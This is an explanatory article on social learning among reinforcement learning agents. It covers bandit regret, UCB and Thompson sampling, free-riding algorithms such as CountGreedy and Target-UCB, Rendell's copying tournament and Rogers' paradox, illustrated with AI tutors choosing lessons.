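# Social learning among populations of reinforcement learning agents

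## What it means for a reinforcement learner to learn from others

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards the actions that have scored well. Research in the field has traditionally concentrated on agents that learn alone, as *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) points out. Social learning adds a second source of information, the behaviour of other agents.

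Suppose a school gives every pupil an AI tutor. Each evening the tutor picks one of ten kinds of lesson, and afterwards the pupil answers a test question right or wrong. The tutor doesn't know at first what helps its pupil, so it learns by trying different lessons. Several hundred other tutors do the same with their own pupils. Each tutor can see which lessons the others choose, but not the other pupils' results, which are private. The case comes from Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, who point out that personal assistants and recommender systems have the same structure.

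Some AI tutors already learn by reinforcement, though not socially. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that letting such an algorithm choose practice problems raised exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) describes similar algorithms that choose feedback in online tutoring.

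### Bandits, regret and exploration

Simplified, the tutor's task is a bandit problem, the most basic task in reinforcement learning. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A player faces a row of machines, or arms, each with an unknown average payout, and chooses one arm per trial. The difficulty is that the player learns about an arm only by pulling it. In richer reinforcement learning problems, an action also changes the situation the agent faces next, as when one lesson prepares a student for the next.

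One of Mirzaei and colleagues' test cases has ten arms, and every pull gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The first four arms give a 1 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. The next five range from 0.3 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, and the tenth has a probability of 0.9. For the tutor, a 1 is a correct answer, so the best kind of lesson works nine times in ten and the next best seven times in ten, but the tutor doesn't know any of these probabilities.

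An agent's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each action. An agent that chooses evenly among the ten arms earns 0.39 per trial on average. An agent with the best policy always pulls the 0.9 arm.

Regret is the reward an agent loses, over a run of trials, by not always choosing the best action. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, write it as a sum over arms, where each term is the gap between the best arm's average reward and that arm's, multiplied by the expected number of times the agent pulls that arm. Each pull of the 0.7 arm adds 0.2 to the regret, and each pull of the 0.05 arm adds 0.85. Over 2,000 trials the evenly spread policy loses 1,020, and an agent that settled on the 0.7 arm from the start would lose 400. Regret counts everything lost along the way, which seems right for a tutor,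 because a pupil can't get back the time spent on useless lessons while the tutor was still working out what to teach.

A greedy agent, which tries every arm once and then always pulls the one with the best average, can miss the best arm. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) give an example in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*. One option always pays 1/2, and another pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. A quarter of the time, the better option pays nothing on its first trial, and the agent never goes back to it. The same can happen with the ten arms. If the 0.9 arm pays 0 on its first pull while any other arm pays 1, the agent never pulls the 0.9 arm again, because its average stays at 0 and the other arm's average can never fall that low. This alone makes the agent miss the best arm in about one run in ten.

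The agent has to explore, sometimes trying an action to learn about it rather than for the immediate reward. A crude way to do this is the ε-greedy rule, which chooses greedily on most trials and at random on a small fraction of them. If that fraction is fixed at 10%, the random trials alone add about 100 units of regret over 2,000 trials, because the agent keeps trying actions it has good reason to think are bad.

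### UCB, Thompson sampling and the price of learning alone

Two better methods recur in nearly all the work on social bandits. The first is UCB ("upper confidence bound"), which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average payout so far and pulls the arm with the highest total. In *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020) give the bonus as √(α ln(t+1) / 2N), where t is the number of trials so far, N is the number of times the agent has pulled that arm, and α controls how much the agent explores.

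With α = 2 and after 1,000 trials, an arm that has averaged 0.9 over 700 pulls has a total of 1.00. An arm that has averaged 0.7 over only 40 pulls has a total of 1.12, so UCB pulls that one despite its lower average. If the agent had already pulled it 80 times with the same average, its total would be 0.99 and UCB would not pull it. An arm's bonus shrinks as the agent pulls it and slowly grows while the agent neglects it.

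Thompson sampling gets a similar effect through chance. For each arm, the agent keeps a distribution of plausible payout probabilities, which starts out flat between 0 and 1 and narrows with every pull. On each trial it draws one number at random from each arm's distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The chance that it pulls an arm therefore equals the probability that the arm is the best, given the data so far. An arm that has paid on 7 of 10 pulls will have a higher draw than one that has paid on 90 of 100 about three times in a hundred, so the agent still tries it occasionally. Mirzaei and colleagues found that Thompson sampling beat both UCB and ε-greedy on their ten-arm problems, which makes it the strongest of the three as a baseline for social learning.

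Neither method ever finishes exploring, and no method could. However often the agent has pulled the 0.7 arm, its mediocre record might be bad luck on an arm that really pays slightly more than 0.9. Each further pull makes this less likely by a factor of roughly e^(−0.154), so an agent that abandons the arm after m pulls has a risk of around e^(−0.154m) of having discarded the best arm. That mistake would lose it reward on every remaining trial, so the risk has to be smaller in a longer run. A run of n trials therefore requires about 6.5 ln n pulls of the 0.7 arm, or roughly 50 when n is 2,000.

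Lai and Robbins proved the general result in 1985. In the version that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give for arms that pay 1 or 0, regret divided by ln n must in the long run be at least the sum, over all the inferior arms, of

gap / kl(p, q), where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Here p is the inferior arm's payout probability and q is the best arm's. The quantity kl measures how quickly data from the inferior arm become distinguishable from data from the best arm. For the ten arms the sum is about 6.2, so in the long run each doubling of the number of trials adds at least about 4.3 to the regret. The theorem covers any agent that does reasonably well on every problem of this type. An agent that always pulls the tenth arm has no regret here, but it would do very badly if someone shuffled the arms. UCB and Thompson sampling both achieve logarithmic growth, so a lone learner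 can't do much better than they do.

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, showed that regret at first grows almost in proportion to the number of trials, and slows to logarithmic growth only in a final phase. A tutor that gives one lesson per school day has perhaps two hundred trials in a year, and it may spend many of them in the early phase, when regret grows fastest.

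All of this applies to an agent that sees only its own pulls. Jung and colleagues proved that an agent watching a competent learner on the same arms can keep its regret below a fixed constant however long the run lasts, even if it sees only the other's actions. Requiring the same arms for both is a large assumption, since two pupils may not respond to the same lessons.

### What one learner can see of another

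How much an agent can learn from others depends first on what it sees of them, which can range from very little to nearly everything.

Action-only observation provides the least information. The tutor sees only that a neighbouring tutor chose quizzes on 40 of the last 50 evenings. These choices don't directly reveal the reward from quizzes. They are evidence about the neighbour, which presumably had some reason to keep choosing quizzes. That reason is relevant to the tutor's own choice if the neighbour is reasonably competent and the two pupils are similar.

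Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, argue that agents normally can't see one another's rewards. A reward is an agent's private signal of how good an experience was, and self-driving cars from rival manufacturers, for instance, have no reason to report their objectives to one another. In the paper's setup, each agent sees the others' actions, the situations in which they act, and what follows, but not their rewards. It then applies a model of its own reward to these observations to estimate what it would have received in the other's place.

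With more information, the learner sees others' actions together with the resulting rewards. If each arm rewards both agents alike, seeing the neighbour's 50 pulls is then as useful as making 50 pulls oneself. Jung and colleagues give restaurant ratings as an everyday example, and a rival drug company's findings as an example of valuable information that the rival would never share. In the bandit experiments in *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026), an agent picks a peer and sees which arm that peer last pulled and the resulting reward. Deciding whether and whom to watch uses some of the same computing budget that the agent needs for acting.

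The next level up is the full record of an experience: the situation, the action, the reward, and the situation that followed. Many reinforcement learners store these records in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, so an agent can add records from others to its own buffer. *Selective Experience Sharing in Reinforcement Learning Enhances Interference Management* (2025) applies this method to base stations in a wireless network. To limit traffic, the stations send each other an experience only when the interference between their cells meets set conditions.

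Sharing more information does not always help a learner more. Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, trained several language models side by side and compared three things they might exchange: complete answers, reward statistics only, or a verified correct answer given to a model that had just failed on the same problem. Sharing verified answers after failures gave the best balance in their tests. Complete answers from another model are hard to train on because standard training methods are designed for data from the learner's own policy, and correcting for the mismatch adds noise.

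In pooling, learners share their actions together with the outcomes, so that one learner's data can train another. The shared data ranges from a list of arm pulls and rewards to a full replay buffer.

Agents can share what they have learned instead of the evidence for it. One way is to average the parameters of their neural networks, which are the numbers that determine how each network behaves. In *Goal-Oriented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Agent Teams* (2025), an agent replaces each parameter θ with (1 − α)θ plus α times the average among nearby agents that have the same goal. The paper recommends keeping α small, so that the neighbours' parameters don't outweigh what the agent has learned for itself. Averaging takes fewer resources than sending whole histories, and it spreads progress quickly. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) observes that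 when one agent in a group hunting prey together improves its policy, the others improve too. Averaging also spreads habits that are peculiar to one agent. A tutor that averages parameters with its neighbour takes on some of the neighbour's habits, including those that suit only the neighbour's pupil.

### Neither imitation nor teamwork

Copying others is an old idea in machine learning, usually called imitation learning. *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) describes its main forms. Behavioural cloning trains the learner to reproduce a teacher's policy directly. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the teacher's behaviour and then trains the learner on it. In observational imitation, the learner can only observe the teacher's behaviour from the outside. In all three forms, someone chooses the teacher in advance.

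A social learner, in the sense that matters for the tutors, has no such guarantee. The agents it observes may be beginners or experts at something else, and they don't intend to teach. Mirzaei and colleagues add that an expert for one learner may not be an expert for another, so the learner has to judge for itself whom to follow. They propose a method for this based on the idea of free energy from physics. The social learner's great advantage over the imitator is that it still receives its own rewards. A perfect clone of an agent that always pulls the 0.7 arm will forever get 0.2 less reward per trial, on average, than it would from the 0.9 arm. A social learner that starts out copying the same agent can notice that the 0.9 arm gives more reward, provided it still pulls that arm now and then.

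Much research on multi-agent systems studies teams, in which all the agents have a common objective and sharing is part of the design. Jha and colleagues contrast this with populations in which each agent pursues its own reward on its own tasks, and may or may not look at what the others have found. The difference affects whether an agent is rewarded for exploration that helps others. If a team member tries a bad arm and its teammates learn from the mistake, their gains count towards its reward as well. If the agents are tutors with separate pupils and separate rewards, one that tries a bad lesson helps the tutors that observe it, but its own pupil gains nothing.

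Learning from others makes free riding possible, which means benefiting from others' exploration while doing little of one's own. An agent that simply maximises its own reward will end up free riding, without any bad intent, whenever watching others means giving up less reward than trying actions itself.

### Three views and what divides them

The first view is that other agents' choices carry information about what works, so a learner that uses this information loses less reward than one that learns alone, even if it never sees another agent's results. The second is that copying leaves a population no better off, because copiers depend on what explorers find, and as copying spreads there are fewer explorers left to copy. The third is that learners should pool their outcomes instead of guessing from each other's behaviour, since knowing what worked is more useful than knowing what another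 agent chose.

The views differ on four questions. Can actions alone guide a learner that has different goals from the agents it watches? Do agents trained only by reward come to learn from others, or do designers have to build in the ability? What happens when every learner in the population watches the others? What has sharing achieved in personalised services that people use?

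## The case for watching what others choose

Watching others helps most when the learners share a task. Suppose every pupil responds to lessons in the same way, so that the ten arms have the same payout probabilities for all the tutors. What works for one pupil will then work equally well for the others, so a tutor that notices what its neighbour keeps choosing can skip much of the trial and error its neighbour went through.

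### Why copying won a tournament of strategies

The best-known evidence comes from biology. Copying is common among animals, which puzzled biologists because, in theory, copiers should often pick up behaviour that is wrong or out of date. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell et al., 2010) describes a contest that offered €10,000 for the best set of rules on when to copy and when to learn alone. It received 104 entries, mostly from academics. The prevailing theory predicted that a mixture of copying and learning alone would do best.

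Each entry controlled agents in a simulated population that faced a bandit with 100 arms. The payoffs came from an exponential distribution, so most arms paid little and a few paid a lot. In every round each arm had a small chance of switching to a new payoff, 1% in the standard setting. An agent could make one of three moves per round:

- Innovate: learn the exact payoff of a random arm that the agent didn't yet know.
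- Observe: see an arm that another agent was using, and roughly what it paid.
- Exploit: pull a known arm and collect the payoff.

Only Exploit earned a payoff, so an agent earned nothing in a round it spent learning. Observe took one round, as Innovate did, but was less reliable. In the standard setting it returned the wrong arm 5% of the time, and the payoff it showed contained random error. It could also show an arm the agent already knew, which wasted the round.

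On average, one agent in fifty died each round, and agents with higher lifetime earnings were more likely to produce the replacements, so successful strategies spread. An entry's score was its average share of the population over the last quarter of a 10,000-round simulation. Entries first competed in pairs, and the ten best then competed together under a range of settings.

Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap's discountmachine won both stages. It and the runner-up learned almost entirely through Observe, and across all the entries, heavier use of Observe went with higher scores. Spending little time learning also helped, as did learning just after payoffs dropped. To test whether copying was responsible, Rendell and colleagues reran part of the final with a version of discountmachine that could learn only by innovating, and it came last. In direct contests between the two versions, the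 innovating one could establish itself only once each payoff had a 50% chance of changing in every round.

This happened even though agents learned nothing new from 53% of the Observe moves in the first stage. Copying won because an agent playing Exploit usually pulls the best arm it knows, so an observer sees arms that someone has already selected, while Innovate returns an arm at random. If a random arm is worth 1 on average, the better of two random arms is worth 1.5 on average, and the best of five about 2.3. The agents provide this filtering only as a side effect of their own choices. When Rendell and colleagues changed the simulation so that copiers could not benefit from it, copying did poorly.

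The top two strategies also dealt with stale information. They valued an arm that had paid w when they learned about it i rounds ago at

w(1 − p)^i + w̄(1 − (1 − p)^i),

where p is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in a given round and w̄ is the average payoff over all arms. The factor (1 − p)^i is the chance that the arm still pays what it did. If an arm paid 10 twenty rounds ago and the average is 2, the formula gives 8.5 when p is 1% and only 3.0 when p is 10%.

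Unlike the tutors, copiers in the tournament saw payoffs, although these were noisy. When Rendell and colleagues made the errors in Observe's results extreme, the rankings barely changed. They concluded that copying is useful even when it gives no information about payoffs. This fits the filtering explanation, since the selection has already happened by the time the copier looks.

The tournament's rules partly explain the size of the victory. *Interactive Restless Multi-armed Bandit Game and Swarm Intelligence Effect* (2015) traces it to the Innovate move, which turned up just one arm. When innovation yields so little and payoffs change slowly, observing is the better way to learn. Innovating would have competed much better with observing if each move had returned the best of five new arms. The winners also depended on having others to copy. The strategies that did best in the tournament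 tended to earn the least when every agent used them, which raises the question of which agents will give up reward to explore.

### Playing the arm that another learner has played most

For bandits whose payouts stay fixed, Jung and colleagues proved their constant limit on a watcher's regret using a free rider that follows a rule called CountGreedy. On every trial, the free rider pulls whichever arm the observed learner has pulled most often so far, ignoring even its own rewards. The limit holds as long as the observed learner is good enough, by a standard defined exactly in the proof.

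If the observed learner has spent more than half of its trials on the best arm, no other arm can have as many pulls, so the free rider pulls the best arm too. The free rider can therefore make a mistake on trial t only if the observed learner has spent at least half of its t − 1 trials on inferior arms. The observed learner loses at least Δ, the gap between the best arm and the second best, on each of those trials, so it must already have lost at least Δ(t − 1)/2. On the tutors' ten arms, where Δ is 0.2, a mistake on trial 1,001 would mean that the observed learner had lost at least 100.

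A competent learner is unlikely to have lost that much, and increasingly so as the run goes on, because its regret grows logarithmically while the threshold grows in proportion to t. How fast this probability falls determines whether the free rider's expected number of mistakes levels off, since that number is the sum of its chances of a mistake on each trial. If the chance on trial t is 1/t², the sum never passes 1.65, but if it is 1/t, the sum reaches 8.2 after 2,000 trials and keeps growing.

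The theorem therefore limits the observed learner's realised regret, the shortfall in the rewards it actually received. For any fraction ε, the chance that this shortfall reaches εT after T trials must shrink at least as fast as 1/T^w, for some w greater than 1. Lucky rewards can offset part of a learner's losses and so reduce the measured shortfall, but the chance that they offset any fixed share of losses as large as Δ(t − 1)/2 shrinks exponentially, so the sum stays finite.

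Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári showed earlier that UCB meets the condition whenever its exploration parameter α is above 1/2. A free rider can therefore copy a UCB learner safely, and in the long run it does better than the learner it copies. The UCB learner never stops exploring, but the free rider doesn't follow it back to inferior arms, because an occasional pull of the 0.7 arm doesn't change which arm is ahead in the count.

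A constant can still be large, which matters to a tutor who has only two hundred evenings in a year. The proof is pessimistic here because it requires the best arm to have more than half of all pulls, when it only needs more than any other arm. By a rough calculation, UCB with α = 2 would spend about 100 of its first 200 trials on the 0.9 arm and about 30 on the 0.7 arm, so the most-pulled arm would usually be clear well before the end of the year.

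Jung and colleagues also proved that watching actions can lose its advantage when the same arms reward the two learners differently.

Even with identical rewards, it isn't enough for the observed learner to have low regret on average. Jung and colleagues show this with a learner whose run is divided into epochs that triple in length. Epoch j lasts from trial 3^j to trial 3^(j+1) − 1. With probability 1/3^j, the learner spends all of epoch j pulling the arm that had the worst record when the epoch began. Otherwise it plays UCB. In the epoch that starts at trial 729, for example, it has a 1 in 729 chance of pulling the worst-looking arm 1,458 times in a row.

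The observed learner's own regret stays logarithmic. Giving up in epoch j adds regret proportional to 3^j but happens with probability only 1/3^j, so the expected regret from giving up is about the same in every epoch, and the number of epochs grows with the logarithm of the run's length. The free rider, however, cannot tell that the observed learner has given up. Halfway through the epoch, the bad arm overtakes all the others in the count, and the free rider pulls it for roughly the remaining 3^j trials.

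Jung and colleagues state that the free rider's regret grows linearly as a result. This overstates the growth, because their sum counts an epoch as lost every time and omits the 1/3^j chance that the learner gives up at all. With that factor included, each epoch adds roughly a constant to the free rider's expected regret, so the regret grows logarithmically. It can't grow linearly beside any learner whose expected regret is logarithmic, because the chance that such a learner has lost Δ(t − 1)/2 by trial t is at most proportional to (ln t)/t, and these chances add up to at most something proportional to (ln T)².

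The counterexample still establishes its main point, because logarithmic regret is unbounded. The free rider loses the advantage that the theorem guarantees, and its regret grows at the kind of rate it could have achieved alone. A free rider that could see the observed learner's rewards would avoid this problem, because the rewards would show that the newly popular arm was bad.

### Target-UCB and the learner's own rewards

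CountGreedy is vulnerable because it throws away the one source of evidence that doesn't depend on the observed agent, the learner's own rewards. A learner that used them would notice after a few pulls that a popular arm paid badly. Lupu, Durand and Precup (2018), in *Leveraging Observational Learning for Exploration in Bandits*, built this into UCB. They call the observed agent the target and their method Target-UCB. It first pulls every arm once, and from then on pulls the arm with the highest value of

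m + √(C ln t / N) × √(max(0, (Ñ − N) / Ñ)).

Here m is the learner's own average reward from the arm, N is the number of times the learner has pulled it, and Ñ is the number of times the target has. C sets the amount of exploration and must be above 3/2. Without the last factor, the formula would be ordinary UCB. That factor is close to 1 when the target has pulled the arm far more often than the learner has, and falls to 0 once the learner has pulled it as often as the target.

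Suppose C = 2 and, after 1,000 trials, the learner has pulled each of two arms 20 times. Plain UCB would give both arms a bonus of 0.83. If the target has pulled one arm 700 times and the other 25 times, Target-UCB gives the popular arm a bonus of 0.82 and the unpopular one 0.37. Once the learner pulls the unpopular arm five more times, that arm's bonus is zero, and the learner will choose it only if its average reward is high enough. The target's choices influence which arms the learner tries but don't enter its estimate of an arm's average reward.

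Lupu and colleagues proved a bound on regret for two arms. They assume that, from some point on, the target has pulled the best arm often enough and that this arm makes up at least a fraction α of its pulls. This α is unrelated to UCB's exploration parameter. With C = 2, the part of the bound that grows with the number of trials T is as follows.

| Learner | Growing part of the bound |
|---|---|
| Target-UCB, if the target has pulled the worse arm fewer than 4 ln T / Δ² times | 4 ln T / Δ |
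| Target-UCB, if the target plays the best arm at least half the time | 12 ln T / Δ |
| Target-UCB, if the target plays the best arm a smaller share α of the time | (1 + √2 + √((1 − α)/α))² ln T / Δ |
| Plain UCB | 8 ln T / Δ |

If the target rarely pulls the worse arm, Target-UCB's upper bound on regret is half of UCB's. These are only upper bounds, so the 12 doesn't mean that Target-UCB does worse than UCB whenever its target is merely decent. But the multiplier rises steeply as the target gets worse, to about 29 when α is 0.1 and over 1,100 when α is 0.001.

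In a follow-up, *Leveraging Observations in Bandits* (2019), the same three researchers stress that regret remains of order ln T even with a very poor target. This guarantee is weak over realistic runs. If the two arms give rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, a learner that pulls the worse one 15,000 times in a row has a regret of 1,500. The bound for α = 0.001 exceeds 100,000 over the same run, so it excludes no possible outcome.

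A bad target harms the learner by removing the best arm's exploration bonus. Suppose the target pulls the best arm once in a thousand trials. The learner soon matches the target's number of pulls of that arm and then gets no bonus for exploring it further. If the learner's few pulls happened to give low rewards, it is left with a low average for the best arm, while the worse arm keeps its bonus because the target pulls it constantly. Plain UCB would return to the best arm on its own, but Target-UCB may have to wait until the target pulls it again.

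If the target never pulls the best arm, that can't happen, and the learner can get stuck just as a greedy agent does. With payout probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the learner's one compulsory pull of the best arm pays nothing in a tenth of runs, and in those runs it never pulls that arm again. Averaged over all runs, this alone adds 0.01 to regret on every later trial, so regret grows linearly. Lupu and colleagues therefore exclude targets that are always wrong.

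Lupu and colleagues used the same two arms in their experiment, across 15,000 trials and 2,000 runs. The target picked the better arm with a fixed probability of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.001, regardless of past rewards. The experiment compared Target-UCB with a greedy follower, which, like CountGreedy, always pulled the arm that the target had chosen most often.

Such a target loses about 150, 750 or 1,500 over the run, depending on how often it is right. Target-UCB settles on the better arm in all three cases, and does so much faster with a better target. With a target that is right once in a thousand trials, the greedy follower pulls the worse arm almost throughout and loses about as much as the target.

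However, Lupu and colleagues acknowledge that a Target-UCB learner with a bad target can end up with more regret than if it had used plain UCB and watched nobody. They leave open how a learner could find out that its target isn't worth following.

Mirzaei and colleagues later tested Target-UCB on the ten arms with a gap of 0.2. It did very well beside an agent that always chose the best arm, and tended to beat their own method until they retuned it. It did poorly when no agent in view preferred the best arm, including when the only agent to watch always chose the second-best one. That agent looks exactly like an expert, because it picks the 0.7 arm as consistently as an expert would pick the 0.9 arm.

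They also paired Target-UCB with agents that were still learning, and it improved on plain UCB only if the observed agent was itself better than UCB. CountGreedy's guarantee, by contrast, covers a free rider that copies an ordinary UCB learner. Target-UCB gives up some of that benefit because it continues to explore for itself, but that exploration also protects it when the observed agent chooses badly.

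Lupu and colleagues described the target loosely enough that it can be several agents, with Ñ counting all their choices together. They also tried networks of 20 learners that all watched one another.

### Reading a learner's estimates from its actions

CountGreedy and Target-UCB use only running totals of another agent's choices, so they miss the information in the order and timing of those choices. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) showed that an observer can work out from a learner's actions which arm is best and how much worse each of the others is. The observer needs to know which algorithm the learner uses and to watch while the learner is still exploring.

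UCB shows why this is possible. When a UCB learner alternates between two arms, the sum of average reward and bonus must be nearly equal for both. The observer can calculate the bonuses because they depend only on the number of pulls. Suppose that after 1,000 trials, with α = 2, a learner is alternating between an arm it has pulled 700 times and one it has pulled 77 times. The bonuses are 0.10 and 0.30, so the observer can infer, without seeing any rewards, that the second arm's average must be about 0.20 lower, which matches the gap between the 0.9 arm and the 0.7 arm.

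A tutor that knew this would know which lesson to copy. If the neighbour's favourite lesson became unavailable, it would also know which one to use instead and how much it would lose by switching.

The precision depends on how much the observed learner explores. Guo and colleagues proved that the error for an arm can't in general be smaller than about 1/(16√n), where n is the expected number of times the learner pulls that arm. An efficient learner abandons bad arms quickly and so reveals little about them. The number of times it pulls an inferior arm grows only with the logarithm of the run's length, so extending the run from 2,000 trials to 4 million lowers the limit for that arm by less than a third.

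The choices of some reasonable learners reveal very little about the arms. One simple method tries arms at random for a fixed period, about 160 trials in a run of 2,000, and then stays with the arm that did best. An observer learns nothing about the arms from the random trials, because the learner would have made the same choices whatever the rewards. The final choice is worth copying, but it doesn't show how close the other arms came.

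The requirement to know a neighbour's exact algorithm is hard to meet when tutors come from different companies. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) relaxes it. The paper assumes only that the learner uses one of a broad family of methods that choose at random, with probabilities that depend on each arm's estimated average and that estimate's uncertainty. This family includes close approximations of Thompson sampling. The observer recovers the learner's current estimates of the gaps, which may be wrong.

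In the simplest case, the learner pulls an arm with probability

q = v((μ − κ) / σ),

where μ is its estimate of the arm's average, σ is its uncertainty, v is a known increasing function, and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer runs this backwards. The uncertainties depend on the pull counts, which are visible, on the learner's starting assumptions and on the noisiness of the rewards, both of which the observer has to know. The unknown κ is the same for every arm, so it cancels out when the observer subtracts one estimate from another.

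If v is the cumulative normal distribution, for example, a probability of 84% means that the estimate is one σ above κ, and 16% means that it is one σ below. Suppose a learner chooses between two arms with these probabilities, and its uncertainty σ is 0.05 for the favourite and 0.10 for the other. Its estimate of the favourite's reward must then be 0.15 higher than its estimate of the other's.

In practice, q is hard to estimate. A tutor sees only one choice per evening from its neighbour, so it would have to combine many evenings to estimate the probabilities behind those choices, and the neighbour keeps learning in the meantime. The calculation also becomes unstable as the observed learner settles on one arm. Once it pulls that arm almost every time, very different beliefs about the other arms lead to practically the same behaviour, and a small error in q becomes a large error in the gap.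 Petriconi and colleagues therefore count only the trials on which the learner pulled an arm other than its favourite while both arms still had a reasonable chance of being chosen.

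## The case that copying leaves a population no better off

Copying only works if another agent has found out which actions give high reward. The free rider in Jung and colleagues' theorem does well beside a UCB learner that explores forever, but other agents learn nothing from the free rider. If copying earns more reward than exploring, other agents have a reason to switch to it, and each one that switches leaves fewer explorers to copy.

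Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, found that this process can end by cancelling the whole benefit of copying. Rogers, an anthropologist, was testing the common assumption that if natural selection produced the capacity for culture, culture must on average help those who have it. One counterexample would be enough to refute this assumption, so Rogers invented a species, the snerdwump.

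### How the gain disappears

Snerdwumps live in an environment that changes from time to time, and the behaviour that suits them best changes with it. Individual learners give up some fitness, meaning number of offspring, to find out what works now. Copiers adopt the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. Offspring inherit their parent's way of learning, so whichever way gives higher fitness spreads through the population.

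*Model 18*, an online tutorial, rebuilds Rogers' model in code. In its version, every agent has a fitness of 1, plus 1 more if its behaviour is right. Individual learning finds the right behaviour half the time and lowers fitness by 0.2, so an individual learner averages 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, whatever the others do. Copying carries no such penalty. The environment stays the same from one generation to the next with probability 0.9. When it changes, every behaviour that was right becomes wrong.

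A copier may have copied another copier, who copied someone else in turn. Every such chain leads back to an individual learner. If a share q of the population copies, that individual learner lived τ generations ago with probability (1 − q)q^(τ−1). The behaviour is right today if the individual learner got it right, which has probability 0.5, and if the environment has not changed in the τ generations since, which has probability 0.9^τ. Adding up all the possible chain lengths gives a copier's average fitness:

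1 + 0.5 × 0.9(1 − q) / (1 − 0.9q).

| Share of copiers | Copier's fitness | Individual learner's fitness | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 1.30 | 1.35 |
| 83% | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 95% | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.16 |
| 100% | 1.00 | none left | 1.00 |

The first copiers beat the individual learners, because almost everyone they can copy checked the environment one generation ago. Copying therefore spreads, and the chains grow longer. The average chain is two generations long when half the population copies, and six when five-sixths do. If more than five-sixths copy, copiers do worse than individual learners, and their numbers fall. The population settles at five-sixths copiers, where everyone averages 1.3, the same as if nobody could copy. This result is known as Rogers' paradox.

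At that equilibrium, everyone has the same fitness as an individual learner, so more accurate copying only increases the number of copiers. Reducing the fitness penalty for individual learning from 0.2 to 0.1, however, lowers the share of copiers to 56% and raises everyone's fitness to 1.4.

Copying does raise the average while less than five-sixths of the population copies. With these numbers, the average peaks at about 1.36, when 55% copy. The gain disappears because agents keep switching to copying as long as they do better by copying. A company that ran all the tutors could hold the share of copiers near the peak. If each tutor belonged to a different company that did what was best for its own pupil, the companies would keep switching their tutors to copying until the gain was gone.

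The argument also depends on the environment changing. If it never changes, copiers take over completely, and their fitness in the formula is 1.5, compared with 1.3 for individual learners. Rogers' paradox therefore doesn't contradict the free-riding theorem, where the arms' payouts stay fixed. The paradox matters for tutors to the extent that pupils' needs change, for example when a pupil masters one kind of exercise and needs another.

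### Copying first and exploring when it fails

Rogers listed several things the model leaves out. Snerdwumps don't prefer to copy successful individuals, they can't improve on what they copy, and their choice between copying and exploring doesn't depend on how good the available information is.

In *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) dropped the assumption that each agent learns in only one way. Their critical social learner copies first and explores only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory.

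With the tutorial's numbers, a population of critical learners has the right behaviour 91% of the time. Copying succeeds for 82% of them, so only 18% lose fitness to individual learning, and average fitness is about 1.87 instead of 1.3. Each critical learner does better as the type becomes more common, because those who explore and succeed leave the right behaviour for the next generation to copy. In the tutorial's simulation, critical learners almost completely replace the other types. Enquist and colleagues found that critical learning competes successfully with the alternatives unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment is very variable, or copying reduces fitness much more than exploring does.

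All this depends on the learner detecting when copying has failed. In the model, it does so immediately and without effort. This is realistic for a tutor if a copied lesson stops working altogether, since a few evenings of wrong answers would show it. But a tutor that copies a lesson with a success rate of 0.7 sees mostly right answers, and it has no evidence that another lesson would have a success rate of 0.9. To find that out, it has to try other lessons, which is the work that copying was supposed to save.

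A conditional social learner uses the opposite order, exploring first and copying only if exploring fails. If a wrong copied behaviour is no better than a random one, the two orders are equally likely to end in success and differ only in cost. The learner should then start with whichever method has the higher chance of success per unit of cost. For example, if exploring works half the time and costs 0.2, and copying costs 0.02, copying first is better as long as copying works more than 5% of the time.

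### When neighbours copy neighbours

That comparison comes from *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (2009), in which Rendell, Fogarty and Laland also tested what happens when agents copy only those nearby. They placed 6,400 simulated agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. An agent's fitness was highest when its behaviour matched the environment and fell as the mismatch grew. When agents could copy others anywhere on the grid and their offspring could land anywhere on it, the results were close to Rogers'.

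When agents copied only their neighbours and their offspring replaced only neighbours, the population could end up worse off than if nobody had copied. Copiers took over almost the whole grid in some settings, and average fitness fell almost to zero.

Copying spreads at the borders between groups, where a copier next to an individual learner gets fresh information without having to learn it itself. The copier therefore does better, and its offspring take over the individual learner's square. Copiers deep inside their own territory do very badly because they copy each other's outdated behaviour, but no individual learner is close enough to replace them. If a mutation produces an individual learner among them, its neighbours immediately copy it, do better than it does, and replace it. In a version where survival also depended on fitness, copying could spread until the population died out.

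Most of this effect comes from where offspring are placed. When agents copied locally but their offspring could land anywhere, the results were the same as in the fully mixed population. Software tutors don't reproduce into neighbouring squares, so the collapse would apply to them only if their replacement were similarly local, for example if schools changed tutors only when a nearby school had better results.

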